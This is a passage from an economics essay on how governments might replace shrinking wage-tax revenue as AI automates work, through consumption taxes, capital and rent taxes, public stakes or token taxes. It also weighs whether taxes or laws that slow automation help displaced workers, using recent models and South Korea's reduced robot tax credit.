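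Those rates understate what some shareholders pay. If a company earns $100, pays $21 in corporate tax and distributes the other $79 to a shareholder in the top bracket, she pays another $19 or so. The total is about $40, slightly more than the top rate on pay. But shareholders can postpone the second tax for decades by not selling, and Axios points out that tax-protected retirement accounts and charitable endowments own much of the country's capital. Taxing gains sooner could therefore raise money without a higher rate.

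Windfall Trust's *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* simulates six scenarios for an average OECD country. Over ten years, total tax revenue is roughly flat under the most favourable assumptions and up to 15 percent lower under the least favourable. Supporting displaced workers would further worsen the budget. Like RAND's, the simulations include gains that reach people as lower prices or free services, which income taxes don't capture.

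### Taxing consumption first

In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) propose that as human work becomes less valuable, governments should at first rely mainly on consumption taxes. They would turn to taxing capital only once AI systems use a large part of the economy's resources for purposes other than human consumption.

They begin with a limit on taxes on pay. Higher rates raise more money from each dollar earned but discourage people from working. If s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people respond, the most that a tax on pay can raise, as a share of GDP, is

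s ÷ (1 + εs)

Taking ε as 0.5, which means that people work about 5 percent more when take-home pay rises 10 percent, gives these results:

| Labour share | Tax rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 45% | 82% | 37% |
| 20% | 91% | 18% |
| 5% | 98% | 5% |

All levels of American government together raise about 25 percent of GDP in taxes. By this formula, if the labour share fell below 29 percent, taxes on pay alone could not raise that much, even at a rate of 88 percent. Political resistance would stop most governments from raising rates nearly that high.

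People pay a consumption tax whether they live on wages or on wealth. If the tax adds 25 percent to all prices, a worker who earns $1,000 can buy only what used to cost $800. A 20 percent tax on her wages would have the same effect. Someone who sells $1,000 of shares and spends the money can also buy only what used to cost $800, but would owe nothing on it under a wage tax. Korinek and Lockwood show that a consumption tax with a constant rate is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth.

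A consumption tax also leaves the reward for saving unchanged. With a 5 percent return, someone who waits a year to spend her $1,000 can buy 5 percent more, with or without the tax. If the government instead takes 20 percent of her return, she can buy only 4 percent more. Korinek and Lockwood argue that taxing ordinary returns discourages the investment that makes the economy grow, so a government that can tax consumption fully should prefer to do so.

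Tabarrok explains why replacing taxes on pay with a consumption tax would help workers more as their share of GDP fell. He expects their share of consumption to match their share of GDP in the long run. If that share is 45 percent, each dollar moved from taxes on pay to a consumption tax saves workers a dollar and costs them 45 cents, for a net gain of 55 cents. Moving taxes worth 5 percent of GDP would give them a net gain of 2.75 percent of GDP without raising total revenue. Federal payroll taxes come to about 6 percent of GDP, which is enough for a shift of that size, but Congress would have to send the new revenue to Social Security.

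People with no income from work would gain nothing from lower taxes on wages and would face higher prices. Poor households also spend a larger share of their income than rich ones. Korinek and Lockwood would address this by paying everyone the same amount out of the revenue. With a 25 percent tax and a yearly payment of $5,000, a household that buys $20,000 worth of goods pays $5,000 in tax and gets all of it back, while one that buys $200,000 worth pays $50,000 and gets the same $5,000.

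The payment does not fully answer the objection about fairness. An owner of AI shares who spends little and reinvests the rest could become very rich before paying much tax, and her wealth gives her influence whether or not she spends it. The tax would also fall on retirees who saved from wages the government had already taxed. Social Security rises with prices, which would partly protect American pensioners, but the government would spend part of the new revenue on the higher pensions.

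The United States would need a tax rate of about 37.5 percent to raise all its tax revenue from consumption. Most rich countries have a value-added tax, which collects a little at each stage of production and leaves a record that makes evasion harder. The US federal government would have to create one. High rates also encourage people to buy from sellers who don't report their sales, or to do at home what they would otherwise pay for. Korinek and Lockwood therefore expect governments may have to tax some goods more than others, or use a moderate tax on capital income as a second-best way to redistribute.

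### Taxing capital later

Consumption taxes would stop working well if AI systems used most of the economy's output to build more data centres, power stations and machines instead of goods for people. Households would buy little of that output, so there would be little to tax. Korinek and Lockwood compare the government at that stage to a forest manager, who has to cut some trees for people to get any wood but must leave enough for later.

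In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 percent. If that capital earned 10 percent a year and its owners reinvested everything after tax, a yearly tax of 4 percent of its value would leave it growing at 6 percent. The result rests on very strong assumptions and describes an economy far from today's, but it shows that even then the best tax rate would depend on how patient people are, not on how fast AI capital could grow.

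Taxing capital heavily too soon might slow the growth on which Tabarrok's reassuring figures depend. ITIF makes the same objection and fears that higher taxes would help rivals such as China, because American semiconductor companies spend about 17.7 percent of their revenue on research and finance it largely out of earnings.

That argument applies less to unusually high profits. Suppose investors would build a data centre for a return of 8 percent and it earns 30 percent. A tax that took half of the extra 22 points would leave them 19 percent, so they would still build it. Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing such profits, which economists call rents, throughout the transition. But officials find it hard to tell a monopoly's profit from the return on a risky investment that succeeded. To avoid penalising risk, the government would have to share in investors' losses as well as their gains.

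The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that the AI tax base is too small and too mobile to raise much money. It cites an optimistic forecast of $1.4 trillion in AI spending next year, and notes that even a 100 percent tax on it would not cover the federal deficit. This is a good argument against expecting AI taxes to pay for large new programmes now, but a weak one for a future in which wages make up a much smaller share of income. In the extreme scenario, yearly capital income before depreciation is about $11 trillion higher than without AI, so an additional 10 percent tax on the increase would raise $1.1 trillion if none of it moved abroad.

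If governments replaced lost wage taxes with higher taxes on profit, companies would move some of that profit abroad. *Rethinking taxation for the age of AI* estimates that profit shifting to tax havens already costs governments hundreds of billions of dollars a year. In 2021 countries agreed to move towards a minimum corporate tax of 15 percent, and one proposal is to raise the minimum to 25 percent or more. If a company faces a 30 percent rate at home and the minimum abroad, moving $100 million of profit saves it $15 million with a 15 percent minimum, but only $5 million with a 25 percent minimum. However, countries that attract companies with low rates have little reason to agree to the increase.

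### Proposals and their timing

AI companies have begun to endorse new taxes. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*, OpenAI supports higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, along with taxes "related to automated labor", but gives no rates. Representative Greg Casar wants to tax AI providers on the tokens (units of text) their models process and on the computing power used to process them. Such a tax would bring in money even if employers dismissed workers before AI companies made a profit. Casar also hopes it would save jobs, which is a different aim from replacing revenue.

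If the only goal were to raise revenue, Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens only when consumers use them. Taxing a hospital's AI system would raise the cost of care and discourage a useful investment. A tax on a person's chatbot subscription works like any other consumption tax. But consumers' token use is a much smaller tax base than businesses', so a government that wants to replace lost wage tax revenue would also have to tax ordinary goods and services.

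ITEP, an American tax research group, sets out three broad options for Congress: sharing gains more fairly through taxes, taxing the specific harms of AI, and acquiring a public stake in AI companies. A public stake has an advantage when nobody knows how profitable AI will be. If the government owned 5 percent of companies that earned $2 trillion a year, its share of the earnings would be $100 billion, and it would receive its part of any dividends without having to pass a new tax. But if AI were less profitable than expected, the stake would lose value just as a recession reduced other revenue. Korinek and Lockwood favour acquiring such stakes early, through a public investment fund, because public stakes do not discourage investment as a tax on ordinary returns does.

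Tax Foundation's *AI Tax Policy* warns against designing the tax system for one forecast and recommends reforms that make sense however AI develops. These could include a broad consumption tax and a smaller gap between tax rates on labour and capital. They probably would not include a heavy tax on computing equipment, which would be costly if AI remained a useful tool and people kept their jobs.

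Waiting for clear evidence risks raising revenue too late, because a new consumption tax needs a law, registered businesses and working software before it raises anything. Congress could introduce one now at a low rate, with a rule that automatically raised it and lowered payroll taxes as wages shrank as a share of the economy. The labour share would be an awkward trigger because it depends on how the self-employed are classified, and reclassifying them moves Greece from second place to twenty-third. Payroll tax receipts as a share of GDP would be easier to measure, and would also fall as more pay moved above the cap on Social Security tax.

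## Rules that slow automation down

If a tax like Casar's, or a law, slowed automation enough, the hypothetical occupation that has to lose 30,000 jobs could shrink through retirements instead of layoffs. But cheaper goods and services would also arrive later, and a government could instead let firms automate at their own pace and compensate the people harmed. The economic case for slowing automation therefore depends on showing that firms automate too fast when left alone. Three recent models each include a different reason why they might.

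### Displaced workers who cannot borrow

A displaced worker usually earns least just after losing her job and more once she has settled into a new one. She would like to borrow against that later income, but banks seldom lend to people without work. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) shows that this lack of credit can make automation too fast even for a government that cares only about efficiency.

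Suppose delaying the automation of a worker's job by a year would give her $1,000 more this year and cost everyone else $1,100 next year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the delay looks wasteful, because $1,100 next year is worth $1,048 today. But if she is behind on her rent, she might be willing to give up $1,200 next year to have $1,000 now. She could then pay the others $1,100 next year and still be better off. Her employer ignores this because it weighs costs and profits at the market interest rate.

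In the model, firms can automate one of two occupations, which lowers pay in that occupation and raises it in the other. Workers can switch occupations only occasionally, and those who switch permanently lose some of their skill and may spend time unemployed or retraining. The government can tax investment in automation. It would have no reason to slow automation if it could give displaced workers enough money that they did not need to borrow, but in the model it cannot.

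Beraja and Zorzi set the model's numbers to match American wages since 1980. Without a tax, the economy completes half of its eventual automation in 16 years. The best tax stretches this to 22 years. The tax starts at about 5 percent of the investment, rises to around 7 percent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Workers in the automated occupation gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent more consumption. Other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations lose 0.08 percent.

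The overall gain is 0.20 percent, or $100 a year for someone who spends $50,000. An earlier draft, Beraja and Zorzi (2022), put it at 4 percent, so the result is very sensitive to the model's design. Fast automation would probably raise the gain, because gains were larger in experiments where pay in the two occupations diverged more quickly than it has since 1980.

Giving displaced workers the same benefit through wage supplements would cost about $19,000 each, or $1.1 trillion for a workforce the size of America's in 1980. Trade Adjustment Assistance at its 2022 budget would be worth $27.6 billion on the same basis. Many tax codes subsidise investment, so Beraja and Zorzi do not conclude that governments must impose a net tax on automation. Cutting the subsidy for a while would have the same effect, as would making employers pay severance when they automate people's jobs.

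### Customers lost to layoffs

People who lose their jobs spend less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that competing firms automate too much because when one firm lays off workers, most of the lost sales are its rivals'.

Using the paper's illustrative proportions, suppose an employee costs $50,000 a year and AI can do her job for $15,000. Replacing her saves her employer $35,000. She recovers 30 percent of her pay from other work or benefits, so her income also falls by $35,000. She used to spend half her income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $17,500 in sales. If the industry has ten equal firms, her old employer loses only $1,750 of that.

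Some jobs are harder to automate than others. Let the extra cost of fitting AI into the work rise steadily from nothing for the easiest job to $50,000 for the hardest. Each firm automates until that extra cost uses up its own gain:

share of jobs automated = (saving − the firm's own lost sales) ÷ $50,000

With ten firms, this is ($35,000 − $1,750) ÷ $50,000, or 66.5 percent. If the firms decided together, they would count the full $17,500 and stop at 35 percent, and every one of them would make more profit. The proposed remedy is a tax on each automated job equal to the sales that it costs other firms:

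| Number of firms | Share of jobs automated without a tax | Tax per job that brings the share down to 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | None |
| 2 | 52.5% | $8,750 |
| 10 | 66.5% | $15,750 |
| Very many | 70% | $17,500 |

A tax on profits would not slow automation, because a firm that keeps 80 percent of its profit still earns the most by automating 66.5 percent of its jobs. A universal basic income would support sales by the same amount however many jobs a firm automated, so it would not change the firm's decision either. A voluntary agreement would collapse because each firm could earn more by breaking it.

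The right tax depends heavily on how much income displaced workers recover. If they lost only 25 percent of their pay, as long-serving Pennsylvania workers did in the 1980s, the tax with ten firms would be $5,625. If they moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too slowly, and the government should subsidise automation.

An opinion article in The Korea Times (2025) opposes robot taxes, arguing that savings from higher productivity return to the economy as wages, profits and lower prices, which create demand for other work. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas at first assume that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. By the paper's formula, the ten firms would still automate about 64 percent of jobs if owners spent half. But the model counts money rather than what it buys, so it understates the benefit when AI raises output. It also has no central bank to revive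 spending by cutting interest rates.

The argument is therefore most convincing for a slump that lower interest rates cannot fix. Falling profits across an industry as layoffs mounted would be a sign of the trap, since cost-cutting technology normally raises profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement is not yet large enough for this to be visible.

### Crowded retraining

*Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), a working paper from Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Buenos Aires, models what happens when too many people need to retrain at once. In the model, AI eventually takes over 35 percent of jobs, regardless of how fast automation happens. Displaced workers retrain for the remaining kinds of work, and roughly a fifth of those waiting succeed each year. When workers are displaced faster than they can retrain, waiting becomes more of a burden. Those who finish retraining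 also compete for the same jobs, which pushes down pay. Both effects lead others to give up and never return.

| | Slow | Best | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of adoption (the model's parameter) | 0.15 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Year in which displacement peaks | 20 | 8 | 3 |
| Share of workers displaced in the peak year | 1.3% | 3.2% | 8.8% |
| Share of people who leave the workforce for good | 6.8% | 10.7% | 14.7% |

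The best speed balances earlier gains in output against the costs of unemployment and of people leaving work permanently. Levy Yeyati argues that firms would go faster because they ignore the crowding they cause. His market speed of 0.90 is only illustrative. After about 33 years, pay in the remaining jobs is higher on the fast path than on the slow one because fewer people compete for them. Anyone who judged the transition by average wages would then prefer the path that drove more people out of work.

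The best speed for automation is higher when retraining can move more people. Suppose courses can move 1,000 people a year out of the invented occupation. Another 3,000 retire each year, so the occupation can shed 4,000 jobs a year without anyone waiting, and the decline should take seven and a half years. If courses can move 7,000 people a year, three years is enough. Levy Yeyati therefore recommends expanding retraining before displacement peaks and then letting adoption speed up. He would also encourage firms to retrain their own staff, so that those workers never join the queue.

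Flexible institutions have a similar effect in the other two models. Wage insurance, for example, gives people money when they cannot borrow and keeps them spending. A country that supports displaced workers well can let automation move faster, and rules that slow automation are partly a substitute for support that a country lacks.

The assumption that people never return to work is too strong, since many of the American factory workers displaced by Chinese imports eventually found jobs again. The main version of Levy Yeyati's model also leaves out new kinds of work and the extra demand for labour in a richer economy, and he acknowledges that omitting that demand overstates the case for intervention. On the other hand, the number of people who complete retraining in the model grows with the length of the queue, while a college with 200 nursing places has a much harder limit.

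### Laws that require a person

American states have begun to pass laws that restrict automation directly. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) describes several:

- Illinois prohibited the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals in 2025. California law defines community college faculty as human.
- California passed a law in 2024 requiring human judgment when algorithms help to make certain sensitive decisions, such as whether a health insurer pays for treatment. States of varied politics have since adopted versions of it.
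- Bills in New York, Maine, Texas, Connecticut and elsewhere would stop AI from replacing various workers, including teachers, journalists and commercial truck drivers.

Many of these laws are meant mainly to protect patients, students or consumers. Like occupational licences, they also preserve some jobs, though perhaps fewer than their wording suggests. Suppose ten clerks at an insurer each decide 20 claims a day. If software prepares every claim and a clerk checks each one in ten minutes, five clerks can handle all 200. If the law requires a person to check only the refusals, and the insurer refuses 20 claims a day, one clerk can check them all in a morning.

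New Jersey legislators have introduced bills for a right to retraining. Such a right would slow automation only if employers had to pay for the retraining. It could ease the crowding in Levy Yeyati's model, but would achieve very little unless it created new places on retraining courses.

Bills in New York would tax companies that replace workers, or deny those companies subsidies. Nevada already charges transport companies an excise tax on autonomous vehicles. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), Virginia lawmakers have approved what seems to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. An electricity tax is a poorly targeted way to slow job losses, because the tax is the same whether the AI replaces a nurse or helps her.

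### South Korea's smaller tax credit

The best evidence on a brake comes from South Korea, which has more robots per manufacturing worker than any other country. It gave firms a tax credit for investing in automation, and in 2018 it reduced the credit for medium-sized and large firms but not for small ones. The cut was 2 percentage points, according to Braun (2026), in *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*, so a $1 million robot cost an affected firm $20,000 more after tax. (ITIF (2026) reports a larger cut for large firms, from 7 to 3 percent.)

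Holtmann, Braun and colleagues used the reform as a natural experiment. Afterwards, investment in automation fell sharply in industries where many firms were affected, and employment at the affected firms rose. Firms short of cash reduced their overall investment, while those with enough cash moved their money to more productive uses. This shift suggests that the old credit had paid for robots that were hardly worth buying.

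ITIF regards the fall in robot installations as a loss because robots raise productivity. That concern applies more to firms that cut investment altogether than to firms that found something more useful to buy. The rise in employment may overstate the benefit to workers as a whole, since affected firms could have hired people away from small firms.

South Korea removed part of a subsidy, so its experience is better evidence on whether governments should pay firms to automate than on how a heavy tax would work. The results also may not apply to AI. A Bank of Korea study, summarised in Asia Business Daily's *Companies Reduced Employment by 2% Due to Robot Adoption*, found that Korean firms that adopted robots reduced employment by about 2 percent, while firms that adopted AI increased it. That study dates from 2024, before AI agents could do much of an office worker's job.

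### What a brake can cost

In *How Much AI-Driven Productivity Growth Do We Want?* (Project Syndicate, 2026), Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, welcomes fast change. He accepts that early industrialisation in Britain brought decades of stagnant or falling wages, and that faster change makes it harder for laid-off workers to find jobs. But because rich countries now have safety nets and far better access to education, he thinks they could absorb productivity growth of 5 or 6 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent at the peak of the internet boom, and that the benefits would clearly outweigh the harms. He adds that people today would be much poorer if earlier generations had "slammed on the brakes" during electrification.

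Strain is right that safety nets change the answer, and Levy Yeyati's model supports him. I am less sure that the American safety net is good enough, because unemployment insurance pays little in some states and places exposed to Chinese imports recovered slowly. His example of electrification is a strong argument against stopping a technology but a weaker one against a short delay. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, later generations lose only 0.08 percent because automation still arrives.

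An indiscriminate delay can be extremely expensive. In the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI raises GDP by 8.3 percent. If a ban held back that entire gain for a year, the United States would lose about $2.8 trillion. It would be much cheaper to compensate the roughly 4 million workers who leave cognitive jobs in that scenario, since the loss comes to more than $600,000 for each of them.

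A small tax costs far less because it stops only the automation that saves least. With a yearly tax of $3,000 per automated job, an employer that would save $2,000 keeps the worker, and one that would save $20,000 automates and pays the tax. The country gives up at most $3,000 of output a year for each job the tax preserves. But a small tax barely delays automation when the technology improves quickly. If a machine's cost falls 2 percent a year and wages stay the same, a 7 percent tax on the machine postpones the day it becomes cheaper than a worker by more than three years. If the cost falls 30 percent a year, the delay is about ten weeks.

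A large tax gives firms a reason to move work abroad. An insurer could have a foreign company process its claims with the same software, and its home country would lose both the clerks' jobs and the tax revenue. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination or a charge at the border, like the ones some governments use for carbon. Laws requiring a human decision are harder to escape this way, because a state can apply them to any insurer that sells policies to its residents.

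Officials would also have to decide what counts as automation. Suppose an insurer's clerks use AI to handle a third more claims, and the insurer stops replacing people who leave. A tax on layoffs would not apply. A tax on tokens would, but it would also charge firms that use AI without cutting jobs. A tax on replaced workers would spare a new insurer that had never employed clerks, giving it an advantage over the old one. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think that payroll and purchasing records could give a good enough estimate. Faivre and Cen are more cautious, and warn that lobbying could weaken a tax while Congress was designing it and that firms might pay it and carry on as before.

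Protection can also outlast its purpose, as New York's limit on taxi medallions did, because the people who benefit would lose so much if it ended. A rule that only humans may provide therapy may be sensible while software makes dangerous mistakes, but if software became safer, the rule would harm the health of patients who could not afford a therapist. Lawmakers could make such a law expire after five years unless they renewed it, though the people it protected would lobby for renewal. Beraja and Zorzi's tax has the advantage of phasing out as workers move.

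### Buying time or only delaying

Suppose a law stops employers from automating the invented occupation for five years, and the occupation then has to shrink by 30 percent within three years. If employers keep replacing people who retire, the occupation still has 100,000 workers when the law ends, and employers then lay off 21,000 of them. If they stop hiring, it has 85,000 workers by then, and they lay off only 6,000.

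A complete ban tends to produce the first result. The work still needs people, so employers keep hiring, and young people train for jobs that will soon disappear. A rule that let employers automate a few percent of the work each year, roughly in line with retirements, would produce something closer to the second. A tax on automation that decreased on a published schedule could do the same if it were large enough to matter, since employers and students would both know when automation would become less expensive.

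The clearest sign that a rule that slows automation is giving workers time to adjust would be a fall in the number of people at risk while it is in force. Fewer newcomers should enter the occupation, retraining places should increase, and workers who leave should find jobs that pay nearly as well as their old ones. After the rule ends, layoffs should be lower than in similar places that never had one. If the same number of people lose their jobs a few years later and do just as badly, the rule has only delayed the harm, and the country has gone without cheaper services in the meantime.

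Researchers would need to follow individual workers to find out whether those who kept their jobs later retired, retrained or lost them, because the Korean study measured investment and jobs at firms, not what happened to each worker. It is too early to know this for workers covered by the state laws, but Illinois could already compare hiring at its community colleges and clinics with hiring in neighbouring states. If Illinois's colleges and clinics are taking on as many young teachers and therapists as ever, and AI would otherwise do much of that work, more people will be at risk of losing their jobs when the law changes.
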